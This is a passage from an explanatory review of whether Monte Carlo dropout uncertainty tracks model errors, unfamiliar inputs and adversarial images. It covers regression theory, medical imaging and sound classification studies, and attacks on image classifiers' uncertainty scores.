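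A convex curve cannot have a peak between two lower points. If the variance is 0.01 at one cluster and 0.02 at the other, it can't exceed 0.02 anywhere on the line between them, however wide the gap. A better optimiser or a different prior can't change this. The variance can still grow without limit beyond the clusters. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide test, disagreement widened past the end of the data, so the test was an easier case than a gap, although their networks were deeper than the theorem covers.

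A convex variance can be correct, as it is for the exact posterior in Bayesian linear regression, where two clusters of data constrain the line between them. Foong and colleagues therefore had to show that the exact posterior of a ReLU network behaves differently. They placed two clusters in a two-dimensional input space and sampled the posterior of a 50-unit network with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate method. They also computed the Gaussian process that the network approaches as its width grows. The two results agreed closely, and both showed much more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters, whereas dropout's uncertainty was as low in the gap as at the clusters.

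When dropout also applies to the inputs, the proof shows only the weaker result that the variance at the origin cannot exceed the highest variance among any set of points surrounding it.

### What deeper networks can do and what they learn

The theorem does not extend to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues prove that two hidden layers are enough to approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance over a bounded region, at any dropout rate strictly between 0 and 1.

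The construction shows how identical masks can produce different spreads at different inputs. Two units in the second hidden layer have the same value, a(x), and feed the output with weights of +1 and −1. If the mask keeps both or drops both, they contribute nothing. If it keeps only one, the output moves up or down by a(x). Their combined contribution has a mean of zero and a variance close to 2r(1 − r)a(x)², where r is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.05, the standard deviation is about 0.31 in the gap, where a(x) is 1, and zero near the data, where a(x) is 0. Other units produce the mean prediction, and each is copied enough times for its dropout noise to average out.

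Gal was therefore right that a fixed dropout rate does not necessarily determine the spread of the output, but training must also find weights that give the right spread at each input. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers on the two clusters, using a dropout rate of 0.05, and compared the standard deviations of their outputs with those of the matching Gaussian process. The dropout standard deviations were often about ten times too small in the gap between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not help.

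To check whether training had simply missed a good solution, Foong and colleagues first fitted a two-layer network directly to a target mean and variance, with the variance correctly peaking in the gap (*Supplement*). They then gradually replaced this target with the ordinary dropout loss, and the peak disappeared. Since the network had started with the right uncertainty, the loss itself must be at least partly responsible.

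They also tested the practical consequences in active learning, where a model chooses which examples to have labelled. Each model started with five labelled examples from a ship-propulsion dataset. It then added the example with the highest predictive variance and retrained, repeating this 50 times. The table gives the final test errors, with random selection for comparison. A model that always predicts the average would score about 1.

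| Hidden layers | Gaussian process: chosen | Gaussian process: random | Dropout: chosen | Dropout: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing examples by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. In a dropout network with one hidden layer, choosing by dropout variance tripled the error compared with random selection. In deeper networks, it did about as well as random selection, with a gain of roughly 10% at three layers. The one-layer network's variance stayed high around clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so the selection kept drawing from them and missed other clusters entirely.

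The result shows that disagreement can stay high where data have accumulated and low where they are missing, on the same task. It doesn't show how often this kind of active learning fails, because Foong and colleagues chose a dataset on which they had seen it fail.

### A direct comparison on small regression problems

Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested both predictions in one experiment. They generated noisy points from a wavy curve, with inputs between −1.3 and 1.3 but none between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted three models to 15, 50 and 150 points: a Gaussian process, a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled from the posterior, and a dropout network with two hidden layers of 32 units. They kept the dropout rate for predictions at 0.15 throughout.

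All three models predicted the curve better with more points. The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had narrow intervals near the data and wide ones in the gap and beyond the ends. The dropout intervals had nearly the same width everywhere. Foong and colleagues' finding that training fails to produce a peak in uncertainty fits this result better than their convexity theorem, which does not explain it because the dropout network had two hidden layers.

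When Djupskås and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise from 0.05 to 0.2, dropout's variance increased by a similar amount near the data and in the gap, so it still did not distinguish the gap from the rest of the range. Verdoja and Kyrki's small network, by contrast, hardly responded to noisier targets.

A two-dimensional version gave the same result with far more data. The dropout network had two layers of 124 units and was trained on 10,000 points, all from outside a circular hole. Its errors were large inside the hole, but its variance was constant across the area. The Gaussian process was trained on only 500 points and was clearly more uncertain inside the hole than outside it.

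Djupskås and colleagues then retrained the one-dimensional network from different random starting weights. Each retrained network had the same flat uncertainty, but their average predictions differed, especially where data were missing. When they combined the passes from several networks, the intervals widened in the gap and beyond the ends, much like those of the Bayesian models. The match was even closer when they trained the networks without dropout. So the expected shape came from differences between trained networks, which is how an ensemble measures uncertainty. The dropout masks added spread without concentrating it where data were missing.

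These experiments used small networks, simple curves and a single dropout rate, which stayed fixed as the dataset grew from 15 points to 150. A learned rate should have reduced the overall width with more data, but it would not necessarily have produced a peak in the gap, because one rate per layer applies to every input. Djupskås and colleagues say that further experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject the method.

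### Unfamiliar images

Dropout has more chances to respond to missing data in larger networks, but there is no exact posterior to compare them with, so researchers train on one kind of image and test on another. Kendall and Gal tested their two image networks on photographs of indoor scenes from an unrelated dataset. After training on the full training sets, variance rose from 2.78 on familiar images to 4.87 on the unrelated ones for distances, and from 0.00136 to 0.0118, almost ninefold, for scene labels. Both results show the increase expected if disagreement responds to the training data.

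For distance estimates, the variance on unrelated indoor photographs fell by about two thirds, from 15.0 with a quarter of the training images to 4.87 with all of them. The variance on familiar images fell by a similar proportion. General visual knowledge could account for some of the fall on unrelated photographs. But the fully trained network had lower variance on unrelated photographs than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on familiar ones (7.73), so a fixed threshold for detecting unfamiliar images with one network would not work for the other. For scene labels, the variance on indoor photographs rose slightly with more training data, from 0.0109 to 0.0118.

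Fellaji and Pennerath show that disagreement, measured by mutual information, can be lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Their MNIST networks had higher average mutual information on pictures of clothing than on digits at every size of network and training set. But their CIFAR-10 networks had lower mutual information on photographs of house numbers than on familiar images when wide networks were trained on few images or narrow networks on many. In both cases, a detector that flagged the images with the highest mutual information as unfamiliar did worse than chance. Ensembles failed under the same conditions, so the reversal is not specific to dropout. Because of this reversal, low disagreement does not prove that an input resembles the training data.

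## Confident errors and needlessly uncertain correct answers

A system that refers inputs with high disagreement to a person can treat an answer in four ways:

| Answer | Passes | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Agree | Accepts it | A correct answer with no extra work |
| Right | Disagree | Refers it | A person checks an answer that was correct |
| Wrong | Agree | Accepts it | A confident error that nobody checks |
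| Wrong | Disagree | Refers it | The error is caught |

Lowering the disagreement threshold for referral to a person catches more errors but also refers more correct answers. Reducing both missed errors and needless referrals requires ranking answers more accurately by how likely they are to be wrong.

### How the two failures arise

Confident errors arise mainly because the thinned networks share weights and training examples. If a cough detector's training recordings contain little speech, the network may learn to classify any short, sharp sound as a cough. Dropout training tends to spread this mistaken rule over many units, so enough of them remain to produce the same error whichever ones a mask removes.

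The passes can also agree on a wrong answer when the input does not determine the right one. *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026) used a network to estimate the velocity of gas around galaxies from images. The spread across passes had no significant correlation with the errors. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the images. If every thinned network predicts the average of the plausible velocities, the passes agree even when the true velocity is far from that average.

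Needless uncertainty mostly affects answers near the decision threshold. If the dropout masks add noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the logit, an input with a logit of 0.4 (a probability of 0.60) gets the opposite answer in about 21% of passes, while an input with a logit of 3 (a probability of 0.95) almost never does. If the probabilities are well calibrated, 60% of the answers at a logit of 0.4 are correct, so most of the answers that vary between passes are correct.

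In the study of pupils' answers by Mitton and colleagues, the predictions referred to a teacher had 1.45 to 1.60 times the error rate of the rest. Together with the reported gains in accuracy, this implies that roughly 60% of the referred predictions were correct. Referring them may still be worthwhile, since the other 40% were wrong. Referrals are harder to justify when dropout masks cause disagreement on answers that the network nearly always gets right, as can happen when dropout noise grows with the size of the output.

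### A cough detector that was less uncertain when wrong

In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) report confident errors by an existing classifier that labels sound recordings as cough or not cough. They left the classifier's weights unchanged. Their main dataset was Coswara, which has 24,322 crowd-sourced recordings, 22% of them coughs. They used half of it to tune settings and the other 12,161 recordings for testing, with 20 dropout passes per recording.

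Predictive entropy averaged 0.451 on wrong answers and 0.571 on right ones, whereas a useful uncertainty score would be higher on wrong answers. When Solkhan and colleagues set aside the half of the recordings with the highest entropy, accuracy on the rest fell from 78.2% to 60.4%. The discarded half must therefore have been 2 × 78.2 − 60.4 = 96.0% correct. A system that accepted the low-entropy half and sent the other half to a person would have accepted about 2,410 of the 2,650 errors. The person would have received roughly 6,080 recordings, of which only about 240 were misclassified.

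A score unrelated to errors would have left accuracy at about 78%. Here the entropy was informative, but higher entropy went with correct answers, so a system that answered the uncertain half and referred the rest would have been right 96% of the time. The same pattern was weaker on ESC-50, a cleaner set of 2,000 environmental sounds, where discarding the uncertain half lowered accuracy from 97.2% to 95.3%.

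The errors followed a pattern. One reviewer listened to 186 false alarms and found that 61% involved speech, mostly people saying letters or counting. Of 176 missed coughs, 29.5% were ordinary, clear coughs. The reviewer classified another 12.5% as "no coughs", which suggests that some of the apparent errors were labeling mistakes, which a measure of the network's uncertainty should not be expected to find.

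### Why the entropy pointed the wrong way

These results are weaker evidence against disagreement than they first appear, because predictive entropy measures total uncertainty, not just disagreement between passes. Solkhan and colleagues did not use mutual information, which measures that disagreement, to reject predictions. They report, without figures, that it was nearly zero for both right and wrong answers, so the passes agreed almost everywhere and nearly all of the predictive entropy came from the entropy of the individual passes. Disagreement failed to flag the errors, but the reversed ranking came from the probabilities within each pass.

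Solkhan and colleagues also do not say what dropout rate they used, or whether the laboratory that supplied the classifier had trained it with dropout. If the classifier was trained without dropout, the Bayesian argument does not apply to it.

The decision threshold probably explains part of the reversal. The classifier reports a cough only when the probability reaches 0.7, but entropy peaks at 0.5. A recording with a cough probability of 0.5 gets the maximum entropy of 0.693 even though it is well below the threshold. A false alarm with a probability of 0.95 has an entropy of only 0.20.

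The reported precision and recall imply that about 2,190 of the 2,650 errors were false alarms. Solkhan and colleagues say that the average over passes closely tracks the ordinary prediction. If so, hardly any false alarm can have an entropy much above 0.611, the value at the 0.7 threshold, while correct non-coughs can reach the maximum. The high threshold compensates for a classifier that gives too many recordings a high cough probability, but the entropy score has no such correction. Measuring uncertainty by the distance from 0.7 would remove the mismatch, although a false alarm at 0.95 would still get a fairly low uncertainty score.

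Recalibrated confidence did much better. Solkhan and colleagues divided the logits by 8.57, which makes the probabilities less extreme, and moved the threshold to 0.54. Keeping the more confident half then raised accuracy by more than 11 points. With two classes, however, dividing every logit by the same number leaves the confidences in the same order. The new threshold equals 0.80 on the original scale, so recalibrating amounts to raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80.

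This makes the entropy results hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. The classifier's mean confidence before recalibration was 94.7%, so more than half of the recordings must have had a confidence above 0.80. The old and new thresholds give the same answers for all of those recordings. If confidence means the larger of the two probabilities, selecting by the original confidence must therefore have kept the same half, with the same accuracy. Predictive entropy also ranks recordings in that order when it is computed from the same probabilities, yet the half it kept was only 60.4% correct.

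A mean confidence of 94.7% also means the average entropy can be at most about 0.21, well below both reported averages. The entropies must have been computed from probabilities very different from those behind the confidence figure, even though the dropout average reportedly stayed close to the ordinary output. The study supports the narrower finding that the passes agreed on many errors, but its reversed entropy ranking needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

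Solkhan and colleagues had more success with embedding distance, which measures how far a recording's internal features are from those of correctly detected coughs. Among recordings classified as coughs, greater distance identified false alarms with an AUROC of 0.86. Among those classified as non-coughs, smaller distance identified missed coughs with an AUROC of 0.82. Since the direction depends on the classification, the distance behaves like a second estimate of whether the sound is a cough. A cutoff that kept 90% of the correctly detected coughs removed 65% of the false alarms and raised precision from 59.9% to 79.5%.

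Solkhan and colleagues chose that cutoff by looking at the test labels, so the gain is overstated. When they chose a cutoff on the tuning data instead, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 82.0% on the tuning data to 34.3% on the test data. The reference features came from the tuning recordings, so coughs in those recordings looked closer to the reference than new coughs did.

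### Tumour outlines: whole images and boundaries

Networks that outline tumours classify every pixel in a scan, and most pixels are easy. In *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty–Error Correlation*, Saumya B (2025) examined whether disagreement among dropout samples identifies the hard ones. The dataset held 3,064 brain scans from 233 patients, and tumours covered about 1.7% of the pixels. Saumya B trained a U-Net, a standard segmentation network, with a dropout rate of 0.3 and measured the variance at each pixel across 50 passes. The table gives the average correlation between variance and error for training on the original images alone and for training that also included altered copies.

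| Alteration in training | Whole image | Predicted tumour boundary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | −0.001 |
| Horizontal flips | 0.30 | 0.037 |
| Rotation | 0.31 | 0.046 |
| Scaling | 0.38 | 0.020 |

Saumya B concludes that variance predicts errors poorly in this setting, and notes that it was also high in places where the network was right. The correlation between variance and error was practically zero at the boundary, where doctors most need help.

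The whole-image correlations are less damning than they look, because errors were rare. The precision and recall of the network trained on unaltered images imply that it misclassified about 0.6% of the pixels. At that error rate, a score that flagged 90% of the errors and only 3% of the correct pixels would have an AUROC of 0.935 but a correlation with error of just 0.36. About 85% of the pixels it flagged would be correct, because correct pixels so greatly outnumber errors.

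The correlation is near zero at the boundary for a different reason, which is that many pixels there have similar confidence, because the edge of a predicted tumour is where the average probability crosses 0.5. Testing only those pixels is like comparing errors and correct answers at equal confidence, and disagreement adds almost no information about which pixels are wrong. Saumya B suggests that predictive entropy might do better at boundaries, but that seems unlikely if the probabilities there are close to 0.5, because predictive entropy would then be near its maximum for both right and wrong pixels.

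Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, report much higher scores on a similar task. They tested two networks, UNet-Res and SegResNet, on three-dimensional scans from 126 patients, with a dropout rate of 0.2 and 20 passes. They trained UNet-Res with dropout. SegResNet was pretrained, and they added dropout to it only at test time. They scored overlap with the true tumour on a scale from 0 to 1.

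| | SegResNet | UNet-Res |
|---|---|---|
| Error-detection AUROC, predictive entropy | 0.977 | 0.975 |
| Error-detection AUROC, mutual information | 0.981 | 0.969 |
| Enhancing tumour: overlap | 0.918 | 0.714 |
| Enhancing tumour: average entropy | 0.336 | 0.054 |

The AUROCs are almost the same, but the networks behave differently on enhancing tumour, the part that doctors use to assess response to treatment. SegResNet's entropy tended to rise with its error there, while UNet-Res had almost no entropy even for patients whose overlap was below 60%. Only UNet-Res was trained with dropout, as the Bayesian argument requires, but the networks differ in too many other ways to conclude that dropout caused the difference.

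Easy background voxels (three-dimensional pixels) can produce an AUROC this high almost by themselves. Suppose that 95% of the correct voxels are far from any tumour and have practically no uncertainty. If the score ranks errors above all of these voxels but does no better than chance at ranking errors above the other 5%, its AUROC is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975. Wong and colleagues warn that class imbalance may inflate their figures. Saumya B's whole-image and boundary results are also consistent with disagreement finding the general area of the tumour but not the mistakes within it.

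Wong and colleagues also report a calibration error of 0.915 for UNet-Res on enhancing tumour, but this cannot be right if the overlap is 0.714. A correctly labelled voxel has a probability within 0.5 of the truth, so a calibration error of 0.915 requires at least 83% of the voxels in the calculation to be mislabelled. The overlap could then be no higher than about 0.29. The low entropy is better evidence of overconfidence because it does not depend on the calibration error.

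Entropy was more useful when averaged over each patient's scan. In the quarter of patients with the highest average SegResNet entropy, the median overlap for the whole tumour was 0.835, compared with 0.925 in the quarter with the lowest. A hospital could use this average to decide which scans to check first, even if it does not show where on the scan the mistake is.

### Errors and unfamiliar images in carotid ultrasound

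The same score can do well on one task and badly on another. *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, by Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues, compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of three networks. The task was to identify patients at high risk of cardiovascular disease from ultrasound images of the carotid arteries in the neck. The dataset had 1,378 images from 689 patients, with a fifth set aside for testing. The dropout system made 110 passes at a dropout rate of 0.35. All the figures below are AUROCs.

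| Task | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Telling high-risk from low-risk patients | 0.595 | 0.649 |
| Detecting its own errors | 0.593 | 0.751 |
| Detecting its own errors at another hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Telling the other hospital's images from familiar ones | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Telling breast scans from familiar images | 0.959 | 0.764 |

Dropout was clearly better at recognising breast scans, which have nothing to do with the task, but much worse at detecting errors on familiar images. Sarafi and colleagues conclude that dropout suits changing conditions and that ensembles suit decisions where confidence matters most. The breast-scan result favours dropout, but the error-detection results at the other hospital show little either way, because they come from only 87 images and both scores are within about one standard error of chance.

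Detecting errors well is difficult when the classifier is weak. Based on its precision and recall, the dropout system classified about 54% of the test images correctly, whereas calling every patient low-risk would have been correct for 73%. The labels depended on whether patients had a cardiovascular event before the scan or within three years of it, and an image of an artery may not contain enough information to predict that. Errors caused by missing information come from input ambiguity, which disagreement is not meant to measure. The ensemble's score was predictive entropy, which includes ambiguity, but Sarafi and colleagues do not specify which score they used for dropout.

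The two systems also used different networks. In the dropout system, the layers that extract features from the image were fixed, and the masks acted only on the layers after them. This placement has the same limitation as last-layer dropout in Shelmanov and colleagues' language model. The study therefore does not isolate the effect of replacing an ensemble with dropout.

### When disagreement catches a confident error

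Disagreement cannot be high when the average probability over passes is close to 0 or 1, but an ordinary run, with dropout off, can be confident even when that average is more moderate. Suppose an ordinary run gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.95. If half the dropout passes give it 0.98 and half give it 0.62, the average is 0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.18. Someone who looked only at the ordinary run would accept the answer, while someone who looked at the passes would see that its probability varies considerably under dropout.

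Hauke and colleagues saw errors like this for all eight findings that their chest X-ray network detects. Most predictions had a small error and a small spread, but some confident errors had a large spread. These cases help explain how dropout improved error detection over confidence alone in their study.

They also tracked the spread during training. At every training set size, the loss on new images fell for the first 20 to 30 rounds and then rose as the network overfitted. The average spread fell and rose with it, even though the ordinary predictions stayed close to 0 or 1. If the masks added constant noise to the logits, the spread should have stayed small while the predictions were extreme, so its rise is evidence that the spread reflects more than ordinary confidence. Growing weights could account for some of the rise, since they increase the dropout noise as well as the logits.

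Hauke and colleagues then gave the results to a clinical decision-support agent based on GPT-5.1, which could accept each finding or order a further check. The agent caught 63% of the network's errors when it received the raw predictions and spreads, and 79% when it received the same information reduced to a warning flag. Among findings with above-median spread, confident misdiagnoses fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. That drop shows the value of the flag more than that of dropout, because the agent had the dropout information in both conditions. A flag based on the prediction alone also raised the share of errors caught, by 11 points, compared with 16 for the flag based on both predictions and spreads.

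*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports another favourable result, for networks that sort brain scans into four classes. When the system withheld the 5% of cases with the highest dropout entropy, accuracy on the rest was about 98%. Accuracy on all cases must have been at least 93%, so withholding those cases can have raised it by at most about five points. Two quite different networks gave almost the same results, but both were tested on the same single public dataset.

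### How the choice of score changes the result

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) show how much the choice of score matters when some errors are worse than others. Their networks graded diabetic eye disease in 7,948 test images, of which 70% showed no disease and 22% showed disease that needed treatment. They trained one network with a dropout rate of 0.3 before its last layer and ran 30 passes. For comparison, they trained a Bayesian network that learns a distribution over its weights.

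Their main measure is the share of patients needing treatment whom the network calls safe, counting only the images it keeps. The first and last columns below show this share averaged over all levels of coverage, where lower is better.

| Score | Dropout: average | Dropout: at 80% coverage | Bayesian network: average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.249 | 29.4% | 0.604 |
| One minus confidence | 0.268 | 34.0% | 0.639 |
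| Mutual information | 0.425 | 45.9% | 0.436 |
| Safe–dangerous disagreement | 0.197 | 31.6% | 0.416 |

With dropout, predictive entropy was far better than mutual information, but in the Bayesian network mutual information was better. A result for one score is therefore not enough to judge whether Monte Carlo dropout works, and the best score may depend on the network. Toure and Stephens attribute the reversal to dropout's cruder approximation of the posterior. Placing dropout only before the last layer may also have contributed.

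The last row uses a score that Toure and Stephens designed for this problem. It is high only when probability moves between a safe grade and a dangerous one from pass to pass, so disagreement between two safe grades doesn't raise it. It had the best average under dropout, although entropy was slightly better at 80% coverage. Disagreement was therefore useful here when the score counted only shifts between safe and dangerous grades.

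Toure and Stephens's score also corrects for a bias against rare classes by dividing each class's variance by its average probability. Networks often give rare grades low probabilities, which limits their variance, so raw variance can be small for the grades where a missed diagnosis would be most serious.

Ensembles are also sensitive to the choice of score. In a test of glaucoma screening, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measured the error rate among the cases a network keeps, averaged over different shares of cases kept. This average was 0.106 when cases were rejected based on the spread among ensemble members, 0.078 with a network's plain confidence, and 0.042 with predictions on altered copies of each image. In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) also found an ordinary single network "highly competitive" at rejecting its own errors on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

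Overall accuracy can hide these differences when one class is much more common than the others. When Toure and Stephens' dropout network kept only the 80% of images with the lowest uncertainty, its accuracy on them was 87.1% using predictive entropy and 86.4% using mutual information. But among the kept patients who needed treatment, it misclassified 29% as safe using predictive entropy and 46% using mutual information.

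## Whether disagreement exposes manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network get it wrong. An attacker might change the pixels of a cat photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, causing a network that had labelled it correctly to call it a dog with high confidence. Unlike natural errors, these come from a deliberate search for the network's weak points, and that search usually raises the network's confidence. Researchers therefore looked for a warning sign other than confidence, and several proposed disagreement among dropout samples.

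### Why altered images might cause disagreement

Most possible arrangements of pixels look like static, and real photographs occupy a thin region among them, often called a manifold. In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) assumed that an attacker's changes push an image off this manifold, because those changes don't correspond to any meaningful change in the scene. Training includes no such images, so it does little to make the thinned networks agree on them. If disagreement measures model uncertainty, it should be high on these images.

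*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) gave an early example using an increasingly altered image of a handwritten 7. An ordinary network confidently mislabeled the image while it still looked like a 7. Dropout networks also mislabeled it, but their averaged predictions were very uncertain.

Feinman and colleagues tested the variance across 50 passes in networks with a dropout rate of 0.5 in their last layers. The table gives the share of altered images with higher variance than their originals.

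| Attack | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One large step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Small steps, stopping at the first error | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Small steps, continuing well past the first error | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Random noise of the same size usually had less effect, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the change in variance. But the two small-step attacks differ only in when they stop, and on CIFAR-10 the longer one lowered the variance in 96% of cases even though it moved images more than four times as far from the originals. Under the manifold argument, the variance should have risen.

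Constant dropout noise would produce the same reversal, because its effect on the probability is largest at the decision boundary. The variance would rise as an altered image approached the boundary, then fall as the network became confident in the wrong class. The variance may therefore have reflected closeness to the boundary more than distance from the training data.

Feinman and colleagues' best detector combined the variance with an estimate of how densely training images of the predicted class surround the new image in the network's last hidden layer. It separated altered images from normal and noisy ones with AUROCs of 0.926 on digits, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on house numbers. It reached 0.954 even on the CIFAR-10 attack that lowered the variance, probably because the density estimate fell in 98.8% of those cases.

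### Attackers who know about the alarm

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-examined ten detectors, including one that used only dropout variance. With 30 passes, this detector caught 96% of the digits altered by older attacks and falsely flagged fewer than 1% of normal images. It caught 75% of the digits and 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs altered by Carlini and Wagner's own stronger attack, which was not designed to evade it.

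They then considered an attacker who knows about the detector. The detector still caught 60% of the altered images from their first attack, but a revised attack succeeded 98% of the time. On digits, attacks also often worked without access to the network itself, since 90% of the images that fooled one network fooled another trained on different data.

Evading the detector did require larger alterations, because an altered image has to fool nearly all the thinned networks. Carlini and Wagner found this about as hard as fooling a separate network whose weights the attacker cannot see. On digits, the average size of the alterations rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which is close to what a person would notice. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, but the alterations remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the most promising of the ten defences and the only one "not completely broken".

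### Ambiguous digits and holes far from the data

Smith and Gal asked whether the choice of uncertainty score affects how well manipulated inputs can be detected. Predictive entropy also rises when an image is ambiguous, so a detector that uses it can wrongly flag unmanipulated images for which mutual information should stay low.

They tested this by blending pairs of handwritten digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels produced a double exposure that resembled no real digit. The second method averaged the digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it, and this produced a plausible digit between the two. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures. This favours the standard reading, since the plausible blends were ambiguous but familiar and the double exposures were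 unfamiliar.

The same technique also revealed a weakness. Smith and Gal compressed each digit image into two numbers so they could map mutual information, including in regions far from any training image. The map had "holes" where the images rebuilt from those numbers were nonsense but the dropout passes agreed. One meaningless scrawl was confidently labeled a 2.

In the holes, the masks produce almost no spread, even though the training data don't settle how to label a meaningless scrawl. This is the opposite of critics' usual complaint, that the masks create spread where there is no real doubt. Smith and Gal argue that it happens because one dropout network explores only the weights near a single solution. When they pooled passes from several separately trained dropout networks, some of the holes filled in. The separate networks must have disagreed there, so a single network's masks had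 missed some model uncertainty. Foong et al. and Djupskås et al. also found too little spread between clusters of data.

Both sides can explain the holes, and an attacker needs only one to avoid detection, whichever explanation is right. Defenders can say that dropout approximates the posterior but too narrowly, as Gal warned it might. Critics can say that random masks don't reliably find the alternative models that the data allow.

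### A favourable result that did not survive

Smith and Gal also tried a more realistic task, telling photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. They used a pretrained network with dropout only before its new last layer, and made 20 passes. AUROC here is the chance that an altered image has a higher score than an unaltered or randomly noisy one. These are the results for the smaller of two alteration sizes:

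| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Basic iterative | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |

Under the two iterative attacks, predictive entropy was nearly always lower on altered images, while mutual information was usually higher. Constant logit noise cannot explain this, because in a two-class network it makes both scores fall as confidence rises. The result would have been good evidence that disagreement contains information beyond confidence.

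However, *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) reports three errors in the code. Information leaked between images in the same test batch, the program cropped the noisy images incorrectly, and it converted class scores into probabilities twice. As a result, the network accepted the noisy images and rejected both the clean and the altered ones, which made detection look better than it was. After the errors were corrected, detection was no better than chance and mutual information had no advantage over predictive entropy. The corrections apply to the cats and dogs experiment, not to the maps of digits.

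Feng and colleagues also compared dropout with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the more accurate method that Foong and colleagues used as a reference. They mixed equal numbers of clean and altered images, rejected the most uncertain ones first, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. Random rejection would score about 50%. When the attack targeted both the answer and the uncertainty, dropout scored 27% on digits and 29% on pictures of clothing, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60% and 41%.

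Feng and colleagues conclude that every method failed, although 60% is better than random rejection. A better approximation to the posterior seems to have helped, as Smith and Gal expected, but it did not make the network safe. The comparison is weaker evidence about disagreement itself, because Feng and colleagues rejected images by predictive entropy.

### Attacks on the uncertainty score

An attacker may be able to do harm without changing the network's answer. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that keep the predicted label but lower the uncertainty of wrong answers or raise that of correct ones. If a hospital refers its most uncertain scans to a doctor, lowering the uncertainty of wrong answers hides errors from the doctor, while raising the uncertainty of correct ones takes up the doctor's time with scans the network had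 right.

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) showed how to raise or lower a dropout network's mutual information, a measure of disagreement among its samples. This doesn't require changing the content of the image or the network's answer, so the score can change without affecting whether the answer is correct. Disagreement is therefore evidence about correctness only when nobody has an interest in manipulating it.

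Other uncertainty scores share this vulnerability, so it does not show that disagreement is dropout noise. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) shifted the predictive entropy of Bayesian networks that do not use dropout, and found it harder to lower than to raise. When Feng and colleagues lowered the uncertainty of clothing pictures shown to digit classifiers, the average accuracy after rejection fell from 84% to 20% for dropout and from 84% to 47% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Such attacks also do not show how well a score ranks errors on ordinary data, because an attacker searches for inputs that such data may never contain.

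Everett and colleagues used their attack to improve training by adding a loss term that makes mutual information grow with the size of the alteration. They tested ensembles of five dropout networks on unfamiliar images. With false alarms limited to 1% of familiar images, ordinary ensembles often missed even pure random noise. The new training raised the detection score from near chance (0.5) to at least 0.75, but reduced classification accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on a subset of ImageNet. Training can evidently make disagreement respond to unfamiliar inputs, but ordinary dropout training does not ensure that it will.

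### Landmines and other recent tests

Researchers still propose using dropout to detect manipulated inputs. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty "rises sharply" when standard attacks alter photographs of faces. Those attacks target the classifier's answer without also trying to evade detection, so the result doesn't address Carlini and Wagner's finding about attackers who know about the detector.

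Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, studied a network that sorts simulated images into grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets. It had a dropout rate of 0.1 before its last layer, and they made 100 passes per image. They did test altered images, but the scores they report are for versions of a single grenade image:

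| Image | Answer | Variance across passes |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade, unaltered | Right | 0.222 |
| Grenade, one-step attack, three sizes | Wrong | 0.278, 0.434, 0.555 |
| Grenade, iterative attack, two sizes | Wrong | 2.454, 5.614 |
| A different image with random noise | Right | 0.839 |

Every altered version scored higher than the original. The smallest increase, from 0.222 to 0.278, is about what sampling error over 100 passes could produce. The correctly classified noisy image scored higher than all three versions from the one-step attack, so any threshold that caught those errors would also have flagged a correct answer. Lekhak and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates, and they caution that the variance may not rise under every attack.

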